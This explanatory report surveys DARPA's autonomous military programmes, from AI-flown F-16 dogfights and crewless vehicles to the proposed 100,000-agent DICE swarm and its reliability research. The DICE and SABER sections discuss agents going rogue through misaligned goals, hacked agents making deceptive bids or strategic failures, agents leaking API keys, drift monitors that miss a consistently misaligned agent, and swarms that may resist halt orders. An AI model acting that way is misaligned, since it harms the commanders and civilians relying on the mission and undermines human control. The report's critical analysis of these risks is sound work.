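DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that adding rewards can encourage behaviour the designers never intended. Their laboratory trained its most advanced practice opponent in stages, starting with easy tasks, and had it fight earlier versions of itself. Once a new version won often enough, the laboratory added it to the pool of opponents and trained the next one.

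In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought an F-16 pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew the simulator in a virtual reality headset. The agent won all five fights with accurate gun attacks, most of them as the two aircraft first met. The pilot survived these early passes only in the fifth fight, but still lost it. The organisers set the rules and starting positions, and the agent made every decision after that, including when to attack.

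The agent won under conditions that favored it. The simulator gave it the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor errors, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge was unrealistic. The pilot's headset displayed similar information, but a computer can use exact numbers much faster than a person can. The simulator also counted pointing at the opponent from the right distance as a hit, without modeling bullets.

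### Moving the agents to a real F-16

An agent trained in simulation learns to fly the simulator, which only approximates the aircraft. A real jet may respond a little later or turn a little less tightly, and these small differences add up over hundreds of control movements. The agent may also have learned tricks that work only in the simulator. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the early ACE simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", so an agent could make a turn that would overload a real airframe without penalty. Engineers added the structural limits before the first live flights.

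DARPA had planned to test the agents on small drones first, but skipped this stage to save a year or more. It tested them instead on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four teams flew it over several days against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems.

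The engineers closed these gaps by changing the software quickly. They retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight to fly the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the crew could switch between versions of an agent during a flight. This improved the agents faster, but each change raised the question of whether earlier safety tests still applied.

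Nobody could prove mathematically that a learned agent would obey the rules, so the team trained and tested the agents on specific requirements. According to a Pentagon update reported by DefenseScoop (2024), the agents had to stay within the aircraft's limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow combat training rules on where a pilot may fire. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, similarly said an agent could be trusted if it achieved the aims of a dogfight while following the norms that human pilots learn.

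The AI's first dogfight against a crewed F-16 took place over California in September 2023. The AI flew defensively at first, then offensively in nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The AI chose the manoeuvres, while people designed each engagement and decided when to begin. Two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

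Officials would not say who won. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Hefron told reporters that the purpose was to show that the agents could be tested safely, and that the win-loss figures were secret for national security reasons. The public therefore has good evidence that AI can fly a close-range fight without an accident under these conditions, but has no results from real flights to show whether it can beat a good pilot.

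The conditions were still much easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a researcher and test pilot, notes that the X-62A's AI did not have to deal with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. It did not have to pick out an enemy on a noisy radar or cope with jamming, and the crewed F-16 was taking part in a planned test.

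DARPA also studied whether people would trust the AI. Test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers with sensors that recorded their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots were relaxed enough to let the AI fly. These measurements are useful for designing a cockpit, but they don't show whether the AI is reliable.

The Air Force planned to use the technology well before these questions were settled. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight. Fortune (2024) reported that the service wanted more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes with AI, the first by 2028, although the technology was "not fully developed". These planes, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, would fly alongside crewed fighters.

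### The VENOM aircraft and combat beyond visual range

DARPA's next air combat programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to produce agents that can fight in groups against enemies too far away to see. DefenseScoop (2022) reported its solicitation in November 2022. Trimble's *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range* describes it as a $70 million programme.

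For flight tests, AIR uses several F-16s that DARPA and the Air Force have converted under a joint project, VENOM. Each has a kit that lets software operate its flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot can use a switch to move between human and AI control. The first converted aircraft flew in June 2026 with a pilot in control, to check the equipment, and an AI agent began flying it in July, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). In the flight that DARPA announced on 16 July, a test pilot took off, handed control to the AI and took it back to land, Aerospace America reported. While the AI flew, the pilot monitored it and could intervene.

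The July flight advanced the equipment more than the autonomy. The X-62A had already flown dogfights, but only one exists. With several converted F-16s, DARPA can test agents on aircraft much closer to those in service, and eventually test several agents together. By September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights between AI-enabled systems as routine.

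Air combat beyond visual range first happened on a large scale in the Vietnam War and has gradually replaced dogfighting as the main type, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). A dogfight is largely a problem of geometry, but at longer range the timing of radar use and missile launches becomes critical. A pilot who switches on a radar may find the enemy but can also give away the aircraft's position. Firing early gives the target time to turn and escape, while waiting may let the enemy fire first.

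An agent in this kind of fight has to act on incomplete and sometimes false information. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, agents were always given their opponent's position. At long range, an agent might have a faint radar return that could be a fighter, a decoy or nothing, and it would have to decide whether to investigate, shoot or leave. With several aircraft on each side, the agents also need to coordinate which one searches and which one fires. DARPA's programme page lists sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and uncertainty among the problems that earlier research had avoided.

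Training for long-range combat is harder too, because the simulator has to include the enemy's radars, missiles, jamming and tactics, which American engineers only partly know. Parnas made a similar objection to missile defence software in 1985. AIR tries to address this by building models that can learn and can estimate their own uncertainty. This should help when the agent meets something slightly unfamiliar, but the estimate can be wrong if the enemy does something nobody thought to simulate.

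AIR's agents have already fought two-against-two air battles in simulation. Li and Castor studied whether machine learning could predict the winners in *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*. Patrick Highland, AIR's new manager, told Shephard that the next flight tests would move from one aircraft to several (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, said in the announcement of that month's flight that many hard questions remained about how well combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it (DARPA, 2026).

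DARPA plans to eventually move the agents from the F-16s to an uncrewed combat aircraft. This would remove the safety pilot, who has been the main protection in every live test so far. A person could still send a command to stop, but only over a communication link that an enemy might jam.

### A helicopter and ships without crews

Flying a helicopter from one place to another is simpler than fighting, and DARPA has done it without a pilot. Its ALIAS programme adds automation to existing aircraft. In 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter with software from its manufacturer, Sikorsky, flew with nobody on board to take the controls if the software made a mistake. People chose the mission, and the software handled the whole flight, from the checks before take-off to the landing, including simulated failures.

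In March 2026 DARPA transferred a Black Hawk with this software to the Army (Jamison, 2026, *DARPA Transfers Autonomous Black Hawk System to Army for Operational Testing*). The helicopter can fly with or without a crew. Its controls send electrical signals instead of relying only on mechanical links, which makes it easier for a computer to fly the helicopter. The Army will test how useful it is in military operations, such as flights where the automation could reduce a crew's workload.

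DARPA has worked on crewless ships for longer. Its 132-foot Sea Hunter was launched in 2016 as an experiment in following submarines, and the Navy later took it over. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2019 that the unarmed ship had sailed about 2,500 miles from Hawaii to California with no crew aboard. People set the destination and the software steered. According to Leidos, which built the ship, an escort vessel accompanied Sea Hunter on its Pacific trials, and people from the escort briefly came aboard to check the engines and electrical systems. The voyage showed that software could navigate for days, but it was a weaker test of whether the ship's machinery could keep running without people to check it.

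DARPA addressed maintenance in a later programme, No Manning Required Ship, which produced the 180-foot Defiant, christened in August 2025. Sea Hunter had room for people during trials, but Defiant's designers left out crew quarters. This saves space and weight, but it also means nobody is there to fix a blocked pump or a failed generator, so the ship needs enough spare capacity to keep going when parts break. On a long voyage, the ability to keep running may matter as much as good navigation software.

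### Driving across open country

DARPA's RACER programme ran from 2021 to about the start of 2026 and took on a harder problem than the desert races of the 2000s. DARPA wanted vehicles to cross rough ground without GPS or a map of the route, at speeds useful to the armed forces. It paid for software that could run on any vehicle with suitable sensors, instead of designing a new vehicle.

RACER's software predicts what lies beyond the ground it can see by combining past experience with current evidence, and it becomes more cautious when the evidence is unclear. Similarly, a driver coming to the top of a small hill on a country road does not brake hard, because roads usually continue on the other side, but slows down if there are cones and a badly parked car ahead. In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), Stuart Young, who managed both RACER and ALIAS, said that engineers could retrain the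 software for new terrain in a day instead of weeks.

In autumn 2025 Army engineers in Texas used a RACER vehicle to carry a mine-clearing charge, a line of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield. The vehicle drove over rough ground to the firing point, so no soldier had to take the charge there. DARPA presented this as autonomy, while the Army's caption in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise* (Davis, 2025) called the vehicle "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions can be fair, since the vehicle found its own way but soldiers had decided where it should go and why.

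Soldiers gave RACER a tougher test that November at the National Training Center in California. A cavalry unit that plays the enemy in exercises sent the vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. The software planned the routes for the task the soldiers had chosen. This was closer to war than a demonstration on an empty range, because the other side was trying to win. Reconnaissance was also the job DARPA had given its autonomous land vehicle in 1983, before that project failed. DARPA titled its account "No Babysitter Needed", but gave no figures for how often a vehicle got stuck or a person had to take over.

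### Four vehicles and a simulated attack

In October 2026, months after DARPA announced that the RACER programme was ending, four of its vehicles were back in use, searching for targets together at Fort Knox in Kentucky. US European Command had asked for the work because it wanted robots that could operate ahead of its front line. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, published by Tom's Hardware in November, brought the test wider notice.

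The test began with a simulated warning from satellite images. An operator gave the four vehicles the mission, and they drove off without drivers. Halfway up a hill, the leading vehicle detected a possible target and stopped to wait for orders, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which summarised the Army's report. Two others moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away. Three of the vehicles also carried a drone that could observe or attack, although the attack in the test was simulated.

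The vehicles handled movement, detection and tracking. The software sent the operator a cropped picture of each detection. Only the operator could approve an attack, so the vehicles did not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Other operators followed the vehicles' movements and messages from a control room.

The operator's choice still depended on the software. If it missed a civilian beside the target or cropped the picture too tightly, the operator might approve an attack without knowing what was there. The approval step is also easy to remove. The Center for Public Integrity noted in 2019 that new American weapons required human approval but could act without it after only minor modifications. The technical problem at Fort Knox was to find and follow a target with several vehicles. Once software can do this, whether it waits for human approval is mostly up to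 the people who design and use it.

The organisers planned another test for December, this time with soldiers. That should show more than the October demonstration, which took place on a prepared range in front of about two dozen military and government visitors.

### From RACER to an Army contract

Overland AI, which supplied vehicles for the Fort Knox test, is an example of how DARPA research reaches the armed forces. The company grew out of a University of Washington robot learning laboratory that worked on RACER, and was founded in 2022, while the programme was still running. It won an $18.6 million contract from the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies. The contract covered software for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, according to Overland AI (2025).

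Overland AI also built its own vehicle, ULTRA. In 2025 soldiers in Missouri used two ULTRAs for 15 practice missions, which included laying smoke and breaching obstacles. In spring 2026 the company took two to a large exercise in Morocco. Soldiers assigned the tasks, and one vehicle carried a machine-gun mount while the other cleared a wire obstacle with explosives, according to Overland AI (2026). The company called these autonomous combat operations, but the gun mount was a standard type that a soldier aims and fires by remote control. Overland AI, which is trying to sell the vehicles, also reported that soldiers learned to plan missions for several of them within hours.

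The U.S. Army moved closer to buying such machines in July 2026. It announced that it had chosen Overland AI, Caterpillar, Forterra and IDV USA to develop prototypes that can clear minefields and other obstacles under enemy fire. The competition suggests that the Army wants the capability, though not necessarily Overland AI's version. DARPA's money helped create the company and its software, and the Army must now decide whether the technology is reliable and affordable enough for ordinary units.

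The Army plans to assess the breaching prototypes in early 2027, according to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). It has also ordered the creation of a new command to bring autonomous systems into its formations, and breaching is among the priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028. There is still little evidence for using such systems on a large scale. One Army study took place entirely in simulation, with 13 soldiers operating a mixed group of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft against a human-controlled enemy for two weeks. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

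## What is DARPA funding in large groups of AI agents?

DARPA's Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) programme aims to find out whether as many as 100,000 AI agents could divide up a mission among themselves. At Fort Knox, by comparison, one operator gave a mission to four vehicles. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions, often using tools or working with other agents. Emergence is group behaviour that nobody designed into any one member, like the shape of a flock of birds.

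DICE is still a plan. DARPA published the solicitation on 10 June 2026 and stopped taking proposals on 25 August. The official listing includes no budget or expected number of awards, and no winners were public by early December. An amendment changed only the wording on the cybersecurity certification that bidders need, so the original targets still apply. DARPA told bidders to assume a start date of 1 February 2027. The Information Processing Techniques Office, which has the same name as the office Licklider once ran, is in charge of the program.

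### Why DARPA wants no central planner

Most systems that combine several AI agents have an orchestrator, a program or agent that hands out tasks and puts the results together. DARPA's 2026 solicitation, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, gives several reasons to do without one. The whole group stops if an enemy destroys the orchestrator, and a hacked orchestrator's errors can spread to every agent.

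An orchestrator also limits how large the group can grow, because it has to read reports from all the agents. A language model can take in only so much text at once, and doubling the length of the reports roughly quadruples the work of relating each part of the text to every other part. The orchestrator also needs working communications. If an enemy jams them, agents at the edge of the group wait for instructions that never arrive. Even with good links, the orchestrator has to receive news of a change before it can send back a new plan.

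These reasons are strong on a battlefield with jamming but weaker elsewhere. DARPA accepts that central planning may suit predictable office work, and expects it to be better for some military tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. There is little evidence so far for decentralised planning. In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, a briefing to bidders, the programme manager Jha (2026) cites an experiment in which agents without a central planner outperformed scripted teams, but acknowledges that such methods have had limited success at scale, even on simple missions such as sharing out a resource.

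The armed forces have a staffing problem too. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* quotes an estimate by the retired general David Petraeus and the scholar Isaac Flanagan that each round-the-clock Predator drone patrol needed nearly 150 people. At a similar ratio, the Pentagon could never use all the drones it plans to buy.

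### An auction without an auctioneer

DARPA's main example of how agents could organise themselves is an auction. The user gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach. An agent with no relevant skill passes the mission to its neighbours. An agent that can do part of the work bids for that part and broadcasts the rest as still open. When the remaining work is small enough for one agent, an agent can bid for all of it. Bids can include a cost, and the agents agree among themselves which bids to accept, perhaps the cheapest.

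Suppose a commander wants fuel delivered to a base that a flood has cut off. A drone's agent bids to survey the roads and announces that the jobs of loading, driving and guarding the fuel are still open. An agent at the depot takes the loading job. Two trucks bid to drive, and one wins because it is closer. An escort vehicle takes the guarding job. No agent needs the whole plan. If the drone crashes, the agents auction only the road survey again. A new truck can join by bidding on any job that is still open.

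DARPA notes that a simple version of this would need several rounds of messages. Dishonest bids are a harder problem. A hacked truck could win a job with the lowest bid and then never set off, or break down when that would do the most harm. DARPA warns applicants about false commitments and "strategically timed failures", and wants the agents to track one another's reputations so that they can ignore unreliable ones.

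The auction is only an example, and teams can propose other methods. They can let agents elect temporary leaders, as long as the group can quickly replace them and has no fixed central authority.

### Phases and targets

Each research team must build an adaptor, a layer of software that attaches to an agent, manages its interactions with other agents and keeps it to its role. Other contractors will build the simulation, supply the agents and run the tests. DARPA bars these contractors from building adaptors, which makes it harder for anyone to design a test that favors their own product.

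The programme is to last 36 months. The targets below come from Jha's briefing.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a whole mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Share of agents that fail or turn hostile | 20%, ordinary failures | 20%, including deliberate deception | 33% |
| Messages needed to replan, for n agents | Order of n² | Order of n log n | Order of n |
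| Reasoning steps for which an agent must keep to its role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

The 33 per cent target is close to a theoretical limit. Computer scientists proved around 1980 that a group whose members cannot authenticate messages cannot be sure of reaching agreement if a third or more of them may lie. The message targets are less demanding than they look, because the number of messages per agent does not rise as the group grows 200 times larger. A million messages among 100,000 agents is ten per agent, the same as in the first two phases.

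The replanning targets limit how many messages agents exchange to recover from a setback, such as losing a fifth of the group. In phase 1, if each of the 500 agents contacts all the others, they send about 500², or 250,000, messages. In phase 2, the number of messages may grow only in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of agents. For 5,000 agents, using logarithms to base 2, that is 5,000 × 12.3, or about 61,000 messages, which is about 12 per agent. Phase 3 allows roughly one message per agent, or 100,000 in total.

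These calculations ignore constant factors, so the actual numbers could be many times higher or lower. But the method still has to change as the group grows, because 100,000 agents that all contacted one another would need about 10 billion messages.

The targets are hard to reconcile. At 250,000 messages, a single recovery in phase 1 would take 50 times as many messages as DARPA expects in the whole mission. When a bidder asked how the two sets of figures relate, DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2026) explained that one is about the efficiency of recovery and the other about the size of the mission. Even so, the targets are compatible only if the constant factor in phase 1 is very small. DARPA calls the targets "notional" and plans to refine them once it has chosen the test missions.

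People could not follow this many messages. Reading just 1 per cent of a million messages, at ten seconds each, would take about 28 hours. DARPA expects its evaluations to take hours or days, so reading even this sample could take longer than the mission itself. Supervisors would have to rely on software to pick out the important messages, and it could miss some of them.

### What the simulations can test

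All the tests will take place in simulation. DARPA's programme page, *DICE*, excludes developing or deploying autonomous systems in the real world, and the agency will not pay for robots. This limits the danger, although commercial AI agents got into real companies' systems in 2026 during tests that were meant to be simulations.

In DARPA's sample mission, AI agents plan and run an entire simulated war. Some agents obtain raw materials from contested areas, others run factories and supply lines, and others deploy units, manage battles and assess the damage. A simulated drone might contain separate agents for navigation, perception and communications, and the group could decide to turn a surveillance drone into a communications relay. The simulation does not need realistic physics, and simple odds could decide who wins a fight, as in a strategy game.

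DARPA plans to compare DICE with a centrally planned system only in phase 1, with 500 agents, although it argues that central planning fails as groups grow. After that, the research teams compete against one another, and the last contest of phase 2 decides which of them continue. A group of 100,000 agents could therefore beat every rival in phase 3 and still do worse than a good central planner would have.

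In phase 3, agents will also create other agents. DARPA describes this in one sentence of the solicitation and does not explain who would approve new agents or limit their number. This matters for the 33 per cent target because a hacked agent that could make more agents like itself might push the hostile share above that level.

The restriction to simulation applies only to the programme, not to later uses of its results. DARPA judges proposals partly on how the technology could reach the armed forces or industry. Some phase 3 missions will stay out of public view, but DARPA expects teams to publish most of their research and code, which other armed forces could then use too.

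### Agents that go rogue

DARPA's plans for DICE mention the possibility of "agents going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission". An instrumental goal is one that an agent adopts as a means to another goal. For example, an agent ordered to keep a supply route open might decide it needs spare trucks and hoard ones that other agents need more.

Jha argues that a group of agents left to itself will drift from its purpose, and supports this with data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Over two weeks in early 2026, more than 100,000 agents wrote over 800,000 posts. A measure of the agents' drift moved from 0.526 to 0.488 in three days, and some agents revealed their users' API keys, which work like passwords. These data are weak evidence about military agents, because the change in the measure was small and more than half of the posts got no response. One analysis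 also found signs of human influence in 55 per cent of the active agents and classed only 15 per cent as autonomous.

Under DARPA's approach, the adaptor monitors agents for signs that they are drifting from their assigned roles or from the mission, and corrects them. If that fails, the other agents isolate the drifting agent. They should be able to do this without knowing whether an enemy hacked it or it went wrong by itself, which is sensible because the cause may be hard to find during a mission. But the group could also misjudge an agent, particularly if several hostile agents work together to discredit one that is working properly.

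One of the measures DARPA suggests for drift would miss an important kind of rogue agent. It splits an agent's error into a constant part, the square of its bias, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next, the variance. Incoherence is then the share of the error that varies:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose ten trucks an hour can cross a bridge. An agent that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 1, the worst possible score. An agent that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0, a perfect score, although its answers are further from the truth. An agent that consistently pursued the wrong goal could also get a perfect score. DARPA asks teams to measure alignment with the mission as well, and they would have to use that measure to detect such an agent.

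The tests may also be too easy. The contractors running the simulation will tell certain agents to behave as if they had failed, been hacked or gone rogue, which is a practical way to check whether the rest of the group notices. But an agent told to act rogue may be easier to recognise than one whose goals have changed gradually over thousands of steps, and DICE could pass every test without encountering an agent that changed gradually.

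DARPA also criticises central planning as "too predictable", yet requires the group's behaviour to "remain predictable". The Debrief's *DARPA Wants to Build an Army of 100,000 AI Agents* describes this tension as central to the programme. An enemy could anticipate a fully scripted group, but a group with too much freedom could drift from its mission. DARPA told bidders that "controlled" means staying within certain bounds, with statistical guarantees, and does not require the same outcome every time. Even if 99.9 per cent of 100,000 agents kept to their roles, 100 would not. DARPA is looking for firmer guarantees in a separate programme called CLARA.

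### When a person must be asked

DARPA says the group will remain under human control. It also told bidders that the group should operate "without continuous human intervention after the initial mission is assigned". Both statements could be true if, for example, a person approved every simulated attack, approved only changes to the plan, or did nothing after giving the first order. DARPA does not say which decisions the agents must refer to a person. When a bidder asked about systems with a human in the loop, the agency replied that the simulation could include simulated human agents, but did not mention approvals.

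None of the programme's general targets measures how quickly a person can stop the group. This is a serious omission because some of the qualities DARPA wants could make the group harder to stop. The agents are supposed to disregard deceptive messages and keep working when links break and a third of the group has failed or turned hostile. The group has no central planner, so an order to halt would have to pass from agent to agent, and each would have to recognise it as genuine. DARPA does require the group to replan when its mission changes, so a new order should be able to spread. Measuring how many agents obey a halt order, and how soon, would show whether this works when communications are poor.

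In January 2026 the Pentagon began a separate $100 million contest for drone swarms that people direct by voice. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and should not control how the drones behave. By contrast, DARPA describes language models and similar systems as the "brains" of the agents in DICE.

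### Drone containers and robot materials

In spring 2026, DARPA also issued two requests for information on self-organising machines. It uses these requests to gather ideas before deciding whether to fund a programme.

DARPA (2026) published the first request on 15 April, with a deadline of 15 May. The agency wanted containers that could store, launch, recover and recharge up to 500 drones with no people on site, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA*. The drones could range from small quadcopters to aircraft weighing 1,320 pounds, and would have to work together for days without GPS. Most military drone containers only launch drones, which people then have to collect and recharge.

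DARPA did not specify the drones' tasks. Trevithick expects they could include surveillance and attack, and notes that such containers could be hidden deep behind enemy lines. In 2025, Ukraine similarly launched drones from trucks inside Russia to attack airbases. The container request is separate from DICE, but the drones in a full container would need coordination on a similar scale. If each of 500 drones carried three agents, as in DARPA's simulated example, the group would have 1,500 agents, three times as many as in the first phase of DICE.

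The second request, which closed on 27 May, was about robots made of materials that can sense, compute and act. DARPA's *Rethinking robotics with physical intelligence* (2026) explains that most robots sense, process and act in separate steps, which takes time and power and often depends on communication links. The agency illustrated its announcement with small plastic grippers that fold into shape when light heats them and can hold more than 24,000 times their own weight. DARPA wants to go further and build some of the robot's decision-making into such materials. It planned an invitation-only workshop for the summer to help shape future programmes.

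A robot of this kind could react very quickly and keep working while an enemy jammed its communications. But it might be harder to correct. Engineers can change a program overnight, as they did with the X-62A, but if a robot's reactions depend on the structure of the material in one of its parts, they might have to replace that part.

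## What does DARPA fund to make AI reliable and lawful?

DARPA also pays researchers to find out when AI fails, how an enemy could fool it and whether an autonomous weapon could obey the laws of war. This work addresses several problems that critics have raised since the 1980s. It has produced useful tests and software, but no general way to guarantee how a learned system will behave. DARPA expects the research to help the armed forces use more AI, so it offers little to people who oppose autonomous weapons altogether.

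### Explanations, deception and backup systems

The Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. A neural network that finds a vehicle in a photograph gives no reason for its answer, so a user can't easily tell whether it recognised the vehicle or something that often appears beside one. Eleven teams built systems that gave reasons, for example by highlighting the part of the picture that most affected the answer. They tested whether people who saw the reasons made better decisions and knew when to distrust the system.

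About 12,700 people took part in these studies. David Gunning, who started the programme, and three colleagues reported in 2021 that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that the explanations did not always improve people's performance. They helped most when the task was hard or the AI was wrong, and got in the way if they took too much effort to understand. The operator at Fort Knox had to approve an attack based on a cropped picture, and in a real fight might have only seconds to read an explanation as well.

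An explanation also gives little protection against an enemy trying to fool the machine. In 2017 researchers put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier misclassified it as a speed limit sign. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme looked for defences that would work against many kinds of attack. Its teams measured how much accuracy a defended model kept under attack. They also released a library of attacks and defences and a platform, Armory, for testing and comparing them. These tools make weak defences easier to expose, but nobody has found a general defence, and attackers who know how a defence works have broken many of them.

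In a third programme, Assured Autonomy, researchers accepted that the learned part of a system might fail and built protection around it. In one demonstration, a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. Separate monitors checked whether the network's outputs were plausible, and the aircraft switched to a safe fallback when they were not. This works well on a taxiway because the plane can stop, but a fighter in a dogfight has no such easy fallback.

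### Attacking battlefield AI before an enemy does

Most tests of deception have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can look inside the model. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the Army officer Nathaniel Bastian said nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm. He manages SABER, a programme that funds a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack military AI in realistic conditions.

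*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail in a reconnaissance or strike mission. The red team can change what a sensor sees, interfere with data and communications, or attack the AI model.

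DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 km/h to 10, so P is 0.5. If T and C are both 0.8 and the weights are equal, R is about 1.43. DARPA wants R to rise by 40 per cent by the last experiment, to 2 in this example. The team could reach that by cutting T and C to 0.5, without slowing the vehicle further.

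R sensibly counts time and cost, because quick, cheap attacks are a serious threat. But it measures how good the attackers are, so a rising score does not mean that anyone has made the vehicle safer. The vehicle's engineers still have to fix what the red team finds.

SABER also excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It covers models that classify what sensors detect. Language models are among the "brains" DARPA proposes for DICE, which would have its largest groups of agents.

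Results will take some time. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award in May, and field tests are still to come. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the red team will examine systems that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years, so some might enter service before the tests end. Outsiders may not learn what the red team finds, because part of the programme is classified.

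Bastian's argument for SABER is partly an argument for deployment. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said the Army needed to know that it could trust uncrewed ground vehicles before using them at full scale. Critics who worry about unreliable machines should welcome that condition, but those who oppose the machines altogether will see the red team as another step towards using them.

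### Predicting what large models can do

Another programme, AI Quantified, does cover language models. It is meant to predict how well a model will do on problems nobody has tested it on. People now mostly evaluate models with quizzes. DARPA's *AIQ* points out that there is no reason to assume a model would give the same answers if someone reworded the questions, let alone in a real operation. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA's call for proposals, states that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist".

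The way people score a test can also make steady improvement look sudden. DARPA cited research which found that some abilities only seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time, and the tester gives credit only when all five are right. If the errors are independent, the model scores 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. A better model that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time scores 59 per cent.

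Mathematicians on the programme try to predict a model's performance from its structure, its training and a limited set of tests. Separate teams then check the predictions on real models. For individual problems, DARPA wants predictions within 5 per cent of the measured result. The first phase also covers whole classes of problems. The second phase covers combinations of these classes, and how to choose the best model design for a given class before training.

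If a theory predicts that a model will identify 80 per cent of vehicles correctly and the test gives 79 per cent, the prediction is accurate, but the model is still wrong about a fifth of the time. Commanders would know how often to expect errors, but not which answers were wrong. They could still use the prediction to decide that the model was not good enough for a particular job.

The programme has two 18-month phases and should run until about January 2028, since DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in January 2025. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a $3.7 million contract to build software that compares the theories with results from full-scale models. By then the company had a workshop paper on how to document such tests, but it did not report a working guarantee.

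DARPA's newest programme in this area is AI Forge, run with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds university research. It covers understanding what happens inside a model, resisting attacks on it, and AI control, which means limiting the harm a system can do even if it tries to get around its instructions. DARPA (2026) links the programme to the White House's AI Action Plan and to "American AI dominance". In its description of the programme, DARPA gives the working hypothesis that shared research on these subjects can speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. An undated listing in GovSignals' *About AI Forge* showed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes.

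### Building rules into the machine

CLARA, which DARPA launched in February 2026, is the programme closest to the guarantees that DICE would need. It is meant to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from written rules and can show each step. Learned systems can do many things but make mistakes that are hard to explain. Rule-based systems are easier to check but work only in narrow areas, as DARPA found with expert systems in the 1980s.

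Companies often attach a reasoning program or a filter to a finished language model. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) calls this a limited safeguard, because the model underneath is as unpredictable as before. DARPA wants researchers to train the two parts together. In DeepProbLog, an existing system that does this, a neural network reads two handwritten digits and a logical rule adds them. If the total is wrong, the training process sends the error back through the rule to correct the network. The network can learn to read digits this way even if nobody labels them individually.

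Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, gives the example of a military system that matches sensors with weapons. The system might contain a rule against picking a target too close to a school bus. With the rule built in, engineers could trace a decision line by line and prove that it followed the rule.

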